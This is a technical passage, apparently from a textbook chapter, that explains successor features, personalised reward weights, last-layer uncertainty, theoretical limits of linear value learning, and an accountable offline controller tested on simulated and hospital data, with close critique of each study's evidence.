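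The penalty for errors can be large. It is 20ε when γ = 0.9 and 200ε when γ = 0.99. The size of ε also depends on the goal. If the estimated number of collisions is off by 0.3, the value is off by 0.15 when w = (1, −0.5) and by 1.2 when w = (1, −4). So successor features that were accurate enough for the old goals may not be accurate enough for a new one.

The guarantee compares the new policy with the old ones, not with the best possible policy. A second theorem does cover the best policy, if the old policies were each optimal for some goal. The loss is then at most

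(2/(1 − γ))·(φ_max · d + ε)

where d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones and φ_max is the greatest length of φ. This supports the intuition that an agent should do well on a goal similar to one it has mastered, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and no estimation error, a distance of 0.5 allows a loss of 10, which is as much as a reward of 1 at every step is worth in total.

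#### How well it works

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 250 navigation tasks in a four-room space. The agent collected three kinds of objects on its way to a goal, and the reward for each kind changed from task to task. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which did about twice as well as learning without reuse. Features learned from the first 20 tasks led to good performance sooner than features that predicted the reward exactly. One suggested reason is that the learned features were active in most situations and so gave more feedback.

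In another test, a simulated robotic arm had to reach 12 targets but trained on only 4 of them. It also got better at reaching the other 8. However, the designers had supplied the distances to all 12 targets as features, including those the unseen tasks needed. The test is good evidence for combining policies but doesn't show that an agent can discover the right features.

The features φ may also be unable to express a new goal. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that guarantees are possible for such goals too, and that the rewards of known tasks can serve as the features.

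### Reward weights for individual users

The weights can also describe a person. If 51% of users prefer one response from a language model and 49% prefer another, a single reward model has to disappoint one of the groups. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each user u their own weights on shared features of the prompt x and response y:

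r_u(x, y) = w_u·φ(x, y)

Each user u has their own weights w_u, whereas the sparse reward models described earlier use the same weights for everyone. The probability that the user prefers y to y′ is the sigmoid of the difference in reward, w_u·[φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]. If the features differ by (1, −2), a user with weights (1, 0.2) prefers y with probability 0.65, and a user with weights (0.2, 1) does so with probability 0.14.

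Training fits the encoder and one weight vector per rater, using comparisons labelled by rater. For a new user, the encoder stays frozen and training fits only the user's weight vector, w_u. Fitting w_u is logistic regression, a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

The main experiments used synthetic users, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features and was tested on 500 new users. With 10 comparisons from each user, it predicted about 70% of their preferences correctly, and it adapted well with 30.

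The most informative comparison is with a model trained on the same kind of data without rater identities. Refitting only its last layer to each user gave no improvement. This makes sense because a refit can only reweight features the encoder already represents. If half the raters like long responses and half dislike them, length has no effect on the average preference, so training does not push the encoder to represent it.

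Testing on these synthetic users favours the method because their preferences are exactly linear in 13 properties. In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for users and kept only the examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority. The method matched or beat both the unadapted model and the refitted one in most cases, although this test didn't involve individual people either.

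They also derive a bound on the prediction error that can guide data collection. With a fixed number of raters, the bound doesn't go to zero however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn rater.

Some weights may be impossible to learn from the available comparisons. If both options always have the same amount of a feature, its weight cancels out and could be anything. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses a similar problem for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of the features accumulated along a path. It builds on an existing method for detecting features that the teaching data leave underspecified, and uses this to decide which comparisons to ask for.

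Once a user's weights are known, generalized policy improvement can use them immediately if successor features for the same φ are available. The 2025 experiments with language models used the simpler approach of generating up to 40 responses and picking the one with the highest reward.

### Refitting the last layer and measuring its uncertainty

When the targets are numbers, such as the total reward that followed an action, refitting the last layer is a linear regression. Let hᵢ be the representation of recorded case i and yᵢ its target. Least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² has the solution

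Λ = Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ + λI,  w = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢhᵢ

The matrix Λ records how much data there is in each direction of h.

Bayesian regression gives the same weights along with a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the noise in the targets is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that before seeing any data we consider each weight normally distributed around zero with variance σ²/λ. After seeing the data, the standard deviation of the value at h is

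σ√(hᵀΛ⁻¹h)

A network whose readout is treated this way has a Bayesian last layer.

If 100 records all have h = (1, 0), with λ = 1 and σ = 1, then Λ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. The standard deviation is 0.10 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), because the records contain no information about the second direction. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) interpret 1/(hᵀΛ⁻¹h) as the effective number of observations in the direction of h. This number is 101 for the first direction and 1 for the second, since the penalty counts as one observation in each direction.

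To choose between two actions, we need the uncertainty of the difference between their values, which we get by putting h(s, a) − h(s, b) into the formula. Suppose the two representations are (2, 5) and (1, 5), so their difference is (1, 0). Separate error bars would show a standard deviation of about 5 for each value, but the difference in value has a standard deviation of only 0.10, because the poorly known second weight affects both actions equally.

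A similar formula holds without the Bayesian assumptions. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows that the error at h is at most β√(hᵀΛ⁻¹h) if the fitted weights are within distance β of the true ones, where the distance gives more weight to directions with more data. The bound still assumes that the true target is linear in h.

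That assumption is the main weakness. For a given σ, the uncertainty depends on where the data lie, not on how well the line fits them, so it can be small even when the true values are far from linear. The formula also assumes that the encoder is correct, so two inputs that the encoder maps to the same features, such as (0, 1) and (5, −4) in the XOR network, get the same uncertainty. If the targets contain the network's own estimates, their errors are not independent, and the formula will tend to understate the uncertainty.

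### Maximising outside the data

A linear function has no maximum, because moving h further in the direction of w always raises the value. An agent that looks for the highest value will therefore favor extreme representations, where there may be no data. For example, if doses of 1, 2 and 3 had benefits of 1, 2 and 3, a readout that is linear in the dose would predict a benefit of 10 for a dose of 10, which might be lethal. Even if the readout is accurate for every recorded dose, a search for the highest predicted benefit will choose a much larger dose, for which the prediction is wrong.

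Choosing the maximum also favours uncertain actions when the errors are purely random. For example, ten actions might all be worth 0. The estimates for nine of them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate for the tenth, which is rare in the data, has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The tenth action has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages about 0.9. Generalized policy improvement takes a maximum over policies as well as actions, so it has more chances to pick an overestimate.

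How to handle this depends on whether the agent can try the action and learn from the result. If it can, trying an overestimated action will correct the estimate, so it makes sense to seek out uncertain actions. Jin and colleagues do this by adding the bonus β√(hᵀΛ⁻¹h) to each value. If the agent only has recorded data, nothing will correct the estimate before someone acts on it, so it is safer to subtract the same term. Suppose action a is worth 1.0 ± 0.1 and action b is worth 1.5 ± 1. Adding the uncertainty gives 1.1 and 2.5, which favours b, while subtracting it gives 0.9 and 0.5, which favours a. Another option, covered in the next section, is to reject actions whose representations can't be reproduced from recorded cases.

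### Whether linear values make learning efficient

If the right features are known and the action value is linear in them, only d weights remain to be learned. A modest number of examples is enough in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning the number of trials needed depends on exactly which quantities are linear in the features. The results below assume that the features are given. They concern tasks with H steps and treat learning as efficient if the number of trials grows polynomially with d and H.

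#### Approximately linear values

Du, Kakade and colleagues proved that approximate linearity isn't enough for efficient learning in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). Their theorem assumes that the action values of all policies are linear up to an error of order √(H/d). Even with only two actions, no randomness and full knowledge of where each action leads, any algorithm can need exponentially many trials to find a nearly optimal policy.

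The proof uses a tree in which the agent chooses left or right at every step and exactly one final position has a reward. With 20 choices, there are about a million final positions. Each position has a feature vector h of length 1 that is nearly perpendicular to all the others at its level, and about 11,000 features are enough to keep the overlaps below 0.1. If w is the feature vector of the rewarded position, w·h is 1 there and within 0.1 of zero at every other final position, so the values are almost linear in the features. But the agent can't find w without finding the reward, and each failed attempt rules out only one position.

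Du and colleagues argue that such cases are not pathological, because almost any randomly chosen features would produce one in this tree. The environment is still unusual, since it gives no sign of progress until the end and most practical tasks do. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that typical tasks are this hard.

#### Exactly linear optimal values

Du and colleagues left open the case in which the optimal action value is exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) settled it, also with a negative result, in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action.) They proved that even an agent with a simulator that can try any action in any situation needs, in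 the worst case, a number of trials exponential in either d or H.

Their construction has exponentially many actions, one of which is always best. At the last step, the difference between the best action and the others is too small to detect because the rewards are random, but it grows by a constant factor with every step back towards the start. It is large at the first step, but the agent can't use data from the end to find the best action. The construction doesn't apply when there are only a few actions.

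Additional assumptions sometimes help. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) describes what happens when the best action is better than all the others by a clear margin. Together with the earlier results, this gives the following picture for exactly linear optimal values:

| Task | How the agent gets data | Trials needed in the worst case |
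|---|---|---|
| No randomness | Ordinary attempts from the start | Polynomial |
| Random rewards, no clear margin | Simulator | Exponential |
| Randomness, clear margin | Simulator | Polynomial |
| Randomness, clear margin | Ordinary attempts from the start | Exponential |

Wen and Van Roy proved the polynomial result for tasks without randomness. Weisz and colleagues also cite a positive result by Shariff and Szepesvári, which applies when the features of all situations and actions lie in the convex hull of a small number of them. The same condition makes exact mixtures of corpus examples possible, and it is just as hard to meet here when there are many features.

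#### Linear transitions

Learning is efficient if the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in the features. Jin and colleagues assume that the expected reward is θ·φ(s, a) and that the probability of each next situation s′ is φ(s, a)·μ(s′), where θ and μ are unknown. The second assumption holds, for example, if the next situation is drawn from one of several fixed distributions and the action affects only the probability of using each one, which φ(s, a) lists. If φ = (0.7, 0.3), the next situation comes from the first distribution with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3.

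The action values of every policy are then linear, because

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)·[θ + Σ μ(s′)V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next situation and the bracket doesn't depend on s or a. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, refits the weights by penalised least squares, and adds the uncertainty bonus. Over T steps, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy is at most of the order √(d³H³T), ignoring logarithms. The bound doesn't depend on the number of situations or actions, and the computation is also polynomial.

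A polynomial bound can still be large. With 10 features, 10 steps per attempt and rewards of at most 1, this bound guarantees an average loss below 1 per attempt only after about 10 million attempts (also ignoring constants). *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) presents a later algorithm that achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

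The assumption is also much stronger than having a linear readout. Training a network to predict values need not make transitions linear in h. Small departures from linearity are tolerable. If the transition probabilities are within ζ of linear, the extra loss is of order ζdH per step. With d = 100 features and H = 20 steps, ζ would have to be well below 1/2,000 for the guarantee to be useful.

#### Cases in between

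*Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) showed that learning from ordinary attempts takes only polynomially many trials if the action values of all policies are exactly linear. Such tasks differ from tasks with linear transitions only because they contain situations where all actions are about equally good. Skipping these situations makes the transitions linear. The paper's algorithm learns which situations to skip, but it is not computationally efficient. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an algorithm that is efficient in both trials and computation when transitions are deterministic. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) shows that learning becomes computationally hard when only some policies are guaranteed to have linear action values.

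Linear Bellman completeness, another intermediate assumption, requires that if the values at the next step are linear in the features, the values calculated from them for the current step are linear too. According to *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026), this assumption makes it possible to learn from few trials if the data are varied enough, but the known methods generally need too much computation. The paper's own solution again covers deterministic transitions. For recorded data, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that a policy can be evaluated efficiently if all policies have linear values, the data cover the relevant situations, and the records contain whole sequences of steps.

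The negative results also apply to deep networks, because having to learn the features can't make the agent's task easier in the worst case. The positive results require features that are fixed in advance and satisfy the assumptions exactly or almost exactly, so they don't carry over to deep networks.

### Training that diverges or loses features

Most value networks learn by bootstrapping, where the target for each step is its reward plus the network's own discounted prediction of the next step's value. This can make the weights grow without limit, even when the correct value is linear in the features.

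A standard example has two situations, a single weight w, and no rewards. The first situation has a feature value of 1 and leads to the second, which has a feature value of 2 and ends the task. Every true value is 0, so w = 0 is exactly right. The network predicts w for the first situation and 2w for the second. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first situation is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is further from zero than the prediction. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 multiplies w by 1.08, and 100 such steps multiply it by about 2,200.

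This happens if the data contain only the first transition. If training also includes the second situation, whose target is 0, each update on it multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth. So divergence is a particular risk when the recorded data don't match the situations the estimates refer to.

Refitting the last layer by least squares doesn't prevent this divergence. On the first transition alone, each unpenalised refit sets w to 1.8 times its previous value, so w diverges even faster. Computing the targets with a frozen copy of the network, a common safeguard, only delays the growth until the copy is next updated. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate weights for each of the H steps, so no set of weights depends on itself, and by capping every value at H.

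Even without divergence, errors can build up over the length of the task. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without Bellman completeness, the values calculated for the current step may not be linear in the features. The algorithm then has to replace them with the nearest linear function, which adds error at every step.

Bootstrapping can also damage the encoder. If rewards are rare, nearly all the early targets are close to zero, and an encoder that maps every situation to almost the same h can fit them well. Its features then have low rank, meaning that h occupies few independent directions over a large set of inputs. The lost distinctions may matter later. If two situations worth 0 and 10 have the same representation, the best a readout can do is predict 5 for both, and refitting it won't help. Further training of the encoder might separate them again, but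 a ReLU unit that is off for every input receives no gradient and stays off.

One can check for rank loss by computing the singular values of h over a large batch at several points in training and seeing whether the number of substantial ones falls. It also helps to compare the network's readout with a newly fitted one, as in the grokking experiments, using the observed total rewards as targets. If both do badly on held-out cases, the encoder may have lost information, although very noisy rewards would produce the same result. Learning successor features should make rank loss less likely because the encoder has to support predictions of several totals, though this also depends on the features in φ not being rare themselves.

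## Choosing actions that recorded cases support

Subtracting an uncertainty term is one way to keep an agent away from actions that have little data behind them. Sun and colleagues' Accountable Offline Controller instead considers only actions whose representations are close to a mixture of recorded ones. It applies SimplEx's mixtures to action values, so each choice comes with a short list of past cases and their outcomes. The controller is "offline" because it learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. Its decisions are "accountable" in that each has a basis in those records, such as those of earlier patients in a similar condition who did well on the same drug.

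### The procedure

1. Give every recorded step a return vᵢ, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of its record.
2. Train an encoder and a linear readout together to predict vᵢ from the observation, the action and the history. The encoder is a recurrent network followed by three ordinary layers.
3. When a decision is due, draw candidate actions uniformly at random from the whole range of possible actions. A sample of 100 generally worked well.
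4. Encode each candidate together with the current observation and history, so that each has its own representation h.
5. For each h, look for a small set of recorded cases whose convex hull encloses it.
6. Find the corpus weights λᵢ that bring the mixture Σ λᵢhᵢ closest to h. The remaining distance is the corpus residual.
7. Estimate the candidate's value as Σ λᵢvᵢ.
8. Drop the candidates with large residuals and take the remaining one with the highest estimate.

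The first two steps happen once and the others at every decision. The controller has no separate policy network, so users can change its behaviour by changing the corpus, without retraining. If a clinical guideline changes, for example, a hospital could remove the cases treated under the old one.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the value vᵢ can be a return, a measure that takes risk into account or, for tasks with many dimensions, a learned action value. If it is a learned action value, the number attached to each past case is itself a prediction, so the cases are much weaker evidence that the action works.

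### The smallest enclosing hull

With d features, at most d + 1 cases are enough to enclose any point in the hull of the whole dataset. For example, a number within the range of a set of numbers lies between two of them, and a point inside the hull of many points in a plane lies inside a triangle formed by three of them. An explanation from a network with four features in its last layer therefore needs at most five cases. With 512 features, it could need 513, which is too many for a doctor to read, so the method needs a narrow last layer.

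Many sets of d + 1 cases may enclose the same point. Sun and colleagues choose the set whose hull has the smallest volume. An advantage over choosing by distance is that the choice stays the same under any invertible linear change of the features, because such a change multiplies every volume by the same factor.

However, a small volume doesn't guarantee that the cases are similar to the new one. The triangle with corners (−10, 0), (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) has an area of 2 and contains the point (0, 0), but its corners are all at least 10 units from that point. The triangle with corners (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (0, 2) also contains the point and has much closer corners, but its area is 6, so the rule would reject it.

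#### The nearest-neighbour shortcut

An exact search is impractical for large datasets. With 100,000 recorded steps and 4 features, there are about 8 × 10²² sets of five cases. Sun and colleagues therefore search only the 2(d + 1) recorded cases nearest to h. In the example, this leaves 10 cases and 252 sets of five. With 100 candidate actions, computing the mixtures took less than 10 seconds per decision on their hardware, which is fast enough for choosing a treatment but too slow for controlling a robot in real time.

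The shortcut also excludes long, thin hulls like the one above, so it may improve the explanations as well as save time. But it uses distances again, so the result depends on how the features are scaled. It can also give a positive residual when the recorded cases do enclose the new one. Suppose there is one feature, with recorded cases at 0, 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 and a new case at 4.9. The four nearest cases are all above 4.9, so the residual is 0.1, although the cases at 0 and 5 enclose the point.

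#### What the proof covers

Sun and colleagues state that if the whole dataset encloses h, the smallest hull exists and the mixture on it is unique. A smallest hull exists because there are finitely many sets of cases to compare. For uniqueness, they repeat the SimplEx result that affinely independent cases allow only one set of weights. This result doesn't show that only one hull has the smallest volume.

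If we add a fourth case at (4, 4) to the three in the SimplEx example, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), two triangles with the same area contain the point (1, 2). One is formed by the original three cases, with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The other is formed by (0, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both have an area of 8, and no smaller triangle of these cases contains the point. Exact ties are rare in real data, but two quite different hulls can easily have nearly the same volume, which leaves little reason to prefer the cases in one to those in the other.

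### Recorded returns and predicted returns

Because the readout is linear, if a representation is an exact mixture of others, the network's prediction for it is the same mixture of their predictions. The controller mixes the recorded returns instead of the predictions. The two results are guaranteed to agree only if the readout fits the chosen cases exactly.

In the SimplEx example, the readout is y = 2h₁ + h₂, and the network predicts 0, 8 and 4 for the three original cases. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the weighted average of these predictions is 4, which is also the network's prediction for the new point. If the recorded returns were 0, 10 and 4, the controller's estimate would be 4.5. It would be 0.5 higher because the network's prediction for the second case is 2 too low and that case has a weight of 1/4.

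Which hull the search finds also matters now. Suppose the fourth case's predicted and recorded returns are both 12. The network's predictions give 4 with either triangle, but the recorded returns give 4.5 with the first triangle and 4 with the second.

If the network consistently underestimates returns for a certain kind of patient, using the recorded returns of similar patients will partly correct the error. But if the second patient was just lucky, the estimate includes some of that luck. If every recorded return has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the mixture above has a standard deviation of 0.61σ. If 50 equally good candidates had independent errors of this size, the highest estimate would be about 1.4σ too high on average. The real bias should be smaller because candidates often share cases.

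The return recorded for an action also depends on the decisions that followed the action. A patient may have done well on a drug because the doctors changed the dose two days later. The controller's estimate is therefore roughly the value of taking an action and then continuing as the doctors in the recorded cases did. This estimate may be too low if the controller's later decisions are better than theirs.

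#### What the residual limits

The error in the controller's estimate is the sum of three parts:

true value − Σ λᵢvᵢ = [true value − (w·h + c)] + w·(h − ĥ) + Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − vᵢ)

Here ĥ is the mixture and yᵢ is the network's prediction for case i. Under the bound that Sun and colleagues take from SimplEx, the middle part is at most ‖w‖ times the residual. Anyone with the records can compute the last part. The method does not limit the first part, which is the network's error on the new case. The residual can be zero even if the true value of an action is 1 and the network predicts 4.

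The residual can also be zero when the past patients received a different treatment from the proposed one. The encoder combines situation and action in one vector and is trained only to predict the return, so a patient given drug A can have a vector close to that of a patient for whom the controller is evaluating drug B. In the extreme case where h is just the predicted return, any patients whose predicted returns can be mixed to match the candidate's give a zero residual. When there are only a few possible actions, a simple fix is to build each candidate's mixture only from cases in which the doctor took that action. For doses, one could require the recorded dose to be within a chosen range of the proposed one.

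#### A filter that always lets something through

In the formal version, the controller rejects any action whose residual exceeds a fixed threshold ε. Choosing ε is hard because the size of the residuals depends on the learned representation. The implementation therefore keeps a fixed share of the candidates, such as the half with the smallest residuals.

Keeping the 50 candidates with the smallest residuals out of 100 guarantees that the controller always has an action to choose, even when none is well supported. All 100 residuals may be large if the patient is unlike any in the records, but 50 candidates still pass. The filter also rejects 50 candidates for an ordinary patient, even though all 100 may be well supported. A safer version would also set an absolute limit on the residual, based on the residuals of ordinary held-out cases, and would hand the decision to a doctor if no candidate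 met it.

### Results on an altered pendulum

The main test used a simulated pendulum that a controller has to swing upright and balance by applying torque. Sun and colleagues made two versions, one of which reverses the torque. A controller isn't given the version and has to infer it from the history. The records came in equal parts from agents trained in each version. The table gives the total reward over 8 runs, where closer to zero is better.

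| Controller | 100,000 recorded steps | 300,000 steps | 600,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Offline Controller | −1.39 ± 1.39 | −1.25 ± 0.40 | −0.60 ± 0.08 |
| Planning with a learned model | −1.50 ± 0.43 | −1.34 ± 0.15 | −1.41 ± 0.26 |
| TD3 (learned action values) | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −12.0 ± 4.7 | −15.3 ± 6.5 |
| Copying the recorded actions | −423 ± 410 | −225 ± 341 | −127 ± 281 |
| One nearest neighbour | −557 ± 257 | −690 ± 153 | −513 ± 131 |
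| Several nearest neighbours | −849 ± 91 | −671 ± 321 | −646 ± 220 |

The controller clearly outperformed the other methods whose choices can be traced to past cases. It did about as well as planning with a learned model when using the two smaller datasets, and better when using the largest. Choosing only actions that recorded cases support therefore did not reduce performance in this task.

The comparison with learned action values is less informative. TD3 is designed for agents that can collect new data, and it doesn't discourage actions outside the records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names BCQ, BEAR, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL as major algorithms that control such actions. The study included none of them, so it can't show that the controller matches the best black-box methods for recorded data.

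#### The filter and the number of neighbours

With 300,000 steps, performance depended heavily on the share of candidates that passed the filter:

| Share of candidates kept | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 30% | −2.05 ± 0.45 |
| 50% | −1.25 ± 0.40 |
| 90% | −503 ± 302 |
| 100% | −853 ± 138 |

This is strong evidence that maximising outside the data is dangerous and that the residual identifies many of the bad candidates. It also suggests that the filter explains more of the advantage over nearest neighbours than the hull does, since the controller did no better than nearest neighbours without the filter. Giving a nearest-neighbour method the same filter would settle the question.

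The best share of candidates to keep varies between tasks. In a maze where two gates lead through a central wall, the average score was 7.0 ± 2.6 when the controller kept 10% of candidates, 2.6 ± 5.1 at 30%, and −3.1 ± 1.0 at 50%. The setting that worked best for the pendulum failed in the maze. Sun and colleagues recommend sampling more actions and keeping a smaller share, which seems sensible. However, they could compare settings by running the controller in a simulator, which a hospital with only records can't do.

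Sun and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours searched. The total reward was −510 ± 311 with 10 neighbours, −1.25 ± 0.40 with 20 and −2.06 ± 0.55 with 100. The search probably failed with 10 because so few neighbours often can't surround the new point. They interpret the slight decline at 100 as showing that the smallest hull is necessary. This doesn't follow, because the 100 nearest cases include the 20 nearest, so an exact search among them would find a hull at least as small. The difference is also small compared with the spreads.

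### Other simulated tasks

In a second maze, four agents each produced 250 trajectories. Two went from the start to different points on the central wall, and the other two went from those points to the final goal. No recorded trajectory covered the whole route, so the controller had to combine two. As expected, the cases it chose came first from both starting agents, then from one of them, and after the wall from the agent that continued from where that one stopped. At each step, a user could see which agents' behaviour the controller was drawing on.

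Sun and colleagues then varied how much of the data came from one starting agent's trajectories. With the original data, the controller took that agent's route in 42 of 100 runs. That number rose to 76 when they included the trajectories four times and fell to 17 when they kept only a quarter of them. The controller still reached the goal in at least 92% of runs at the original and lower sampling rates, so users can influence its choice between two good routes.

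But copying a case doesn't change any convex hull, so exact minimal hulls would have stayed the same. The shortcut probably caused the change, because copies displace other cases from the nearest neighbours. Duplicate records in a hospital's database could therefore accidentally change its treatment recommendations.

Results on a simulated lunar lander were more mixed when data were scarce. With 100,000 recorded steps, the controller scored 101 ± 175, below the recorded trajectories' average of 150. With 200,000, it scored 185, and the recorded average was 208. With 300,000 or more, it scored above the recorded average, and with a million it reached 254, about the same as TD3. The pendulum results are therefore the main support for the claim that the method suits small datasets, and even the smallest pendulum dataset had 100,000 steps.

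#### The walker and its cloned policy

Drawing actions at random works badly when an action has many dimensions. An action for a simulated two-legged walker consists of four numbers, and a hundred random draws cover this space about as densely as a grid with three values per number. The controller scored only −90 ± 14 with a million recorded steps.

Sun and colleagues then trained a second network to copy the recorded actions and used it to propose the candidates. The controller's score rose to 277 ± 83, compared with 209 ± 96 for the copying network alone and an average of 202 for the recorded trajectories. So the proposals account for most of the recovery. Choosing among them by value seems to help further, although the gain of 68 is smaller than either spread. The combination is also harder to explain, because the past cases show why the controller chose one proposal over another but not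 why the copying network proposed those actions rather than others.

They used the same task to test the residual as an alarm. While a trained network controlled the walker, the residual stayed near zero during normal walking. After step 500 they added random noise to the actions, and the residual rose sharply as the reward fell. The average over 10 runs showed the same pattern. This noise is easy to detect because the encoder receives the action as an input. A worn joint, for example, would change only how the walker responds to its actions and might take longer to detect.

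Sun and colleagues have published code with instructions for reproducing the pendulum, maze and hospital experiments, but not the walker experiments.

### Imitating hospital decisions

Many medical records contain no reward, so Sun and colleagues use an imitation variant for them. The encoder receives the observation and history but no candidate action, and the readout predicts what the doctor did. The controller finds a hull of recorded patients around the new patient and takes a weighted average of their recorded actions. If patients with a total weight of 0.8 received oxygen and the others didn't, the output is 0.8. As with returns, this equals the network's prediction only if the readout fits those patients exactly.

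The data came from more than 6,000 patients on a general ward in California, with 8 fixed measurements and 35 that changed over time. The decision was whether to use an oxygen therapy device. Sun and colleagues held out about one eleventh of the data for testing. Over 10 runs, the imitation variant agreed with the doctors about as often as a neural network trained to copy them did. Nearest neighbours and a linear model combined accuracy and transparency less well.

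Agreement with doctors is the right measure of imitation, but it doesn't show that the decisions were good for patients. If doctors gave oxygen too often, a perfect imitator would too.

The hull may be more useful as a warning when it is mixed, containing both patients who received oxygen and patients who didn't. Near the boundary between these groups, a patient's nearest neighbours can all be on one side, but the hull has to surround the patient and so may include both groups. Sun and colleagues show several such patients and suggest that doctors look at these cases more closely. That is reasonable advice, but they didn't count how often a mixed hull accompanied a wrong prediction. A hull may also be mixed because both treatments were acceptable for similar patients.

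### Removing trajectories and retraining

The controller's corpus weights describe how an estimate is put together, but finding out which records caused a policy to choose an action requires changing the records and retraining. Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2023 called trajectory attribution. It encodes each recorded trajectory as a vector, sorts the trajectories into groups, and trains a new agent without each group in turn. It then attributes the decision to the group whose removal changes the action most. If several groups tie, it picks the one whose removal changes the overall data least.

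In a small grid world, removing one of 10 groups changed 2–14% of the agent's actions, so the method could distinguish between groups. In the submarine game Seaquest, removing any of the 8 groups changed 90–94% of the actions. When every removal has such a large effect, it is hard to say which group explains a decision. The two groups whose removal changed the data least received 57% of the attributions, which suggests that the tie-breaking rule may have influenced the results. Retraining on all the data with different random starting weights would show how many actions change because of the starting weights alone.

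In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the findings. They partly confirmed that agents trained on fewer trajectories expect less reward at the start, that each group of trajectories shows a recognisable behaviour, and that trajectories far from the current situation can affect a decision. In the game Q*Bert, however, they found the opposite result for expected reward. They could not support the original claim, based on a study with ten participants, that people correctly identify the influential trajectories.

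Later work mostly changes what actions are attributed to. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to short segments, because a long trajectory can contain several behaviours. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) points out that the original groups can be hard to interpret, and ranks trajectories by an importance measure based on the agent's value function. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends data attribution to agents that are still collecting experience, and *TREX* (2026) uses trajectories to explain agents with several objectives.

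These methods and the controller serve different purposes, as do removal effects and representer values for training examples. To check whether a batch of faulty records affected its policy, a hospital should remove the batch and retrain. A doctor comparing a patient with earlier ones needs something like the controller's list, which doesn't require retraining for every explanation.

### When similar patients are misleading

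Suppose a controller recommends against a drug because similar patients did better without it. Whether this justifies the recommendation depends on why those patients didn't get the drug. Doctors often react to things that no one records, such as how ill a patient looks. These can affect both the treatment and the outcome, a problem statisticians call confounding.

For example, suppose all patients look the same in the records, but half are severely ill. The drug helps both groups:

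| Patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Share given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Mildly ill | 90% | 80% | 10% |

If every patient received the drug, 70% would survive, compared with 55% if none did. But nine out of ten treated patients in the records were severely ill, so only 54% of treated patients survived. Most untreated patients were mildly ill, and 75% of all untreated patients survived. A controller that compares these recorded survival rates will therefore withhold the drug, even though it helps both severely and mildly ill patients.

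None of the controller's safeguards would detect this. The new patient looks exactly like the recorded ones, so the residual is zero for both actions. The network predicts the recorded survival rates correctly, and more records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. Requiring the past patients to have received the same treatment doesn't help either.

Sun and colleagues warn that similar patients can respond differently to the same treatment, and they advise caution when outcomes within the corpus vary widely. But such variation could come from chance or from a hidden cause, and the variation alone doesn't show which. In a more extreme case, if doctors treated only the severely ill and all of them died while all the untreated patients survived, outcomes wouldn't vary within either group.

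The pendulum experiment also has a hidden cause, because the direction of the torque affects both the recorded actions and their results. But a controller can discover the direction from how the pendulum responds to the first few actions. A patient's history can help in the same way if, for example, we can infer what the doctors thought from an earlier transfer to intensive care. The history can't help with causes that leave no trace in the records, and the experiment doesn't test such causes.

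The best remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. When that isn't possible, researchers can ask doctors what they based their decisions on and start recording it. They can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reverse a recommendation. Suppose doctors in the example give the drug to a share p of the severely ill and 1 − p of the mildly ill. The recorded survival rates are then 90 − 40p percent with the drug and 30 + 50p percent without it, so choosing the higher rate gives the wrong answer once p exceeds two thirds. If doctors say they hardly considered severity, the recommendation is easier to trust.

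The imitation variant relies on a weaker claim, that doctors treated similar patients in a certain way, and confounding doesn't make this false. But the imitator lacks information the doctors had. In the example, the doctors gave the drug to half of all patients, mostly the severely ill, while the imitator can only assign every patient the same 0.5 probability of receiving it.
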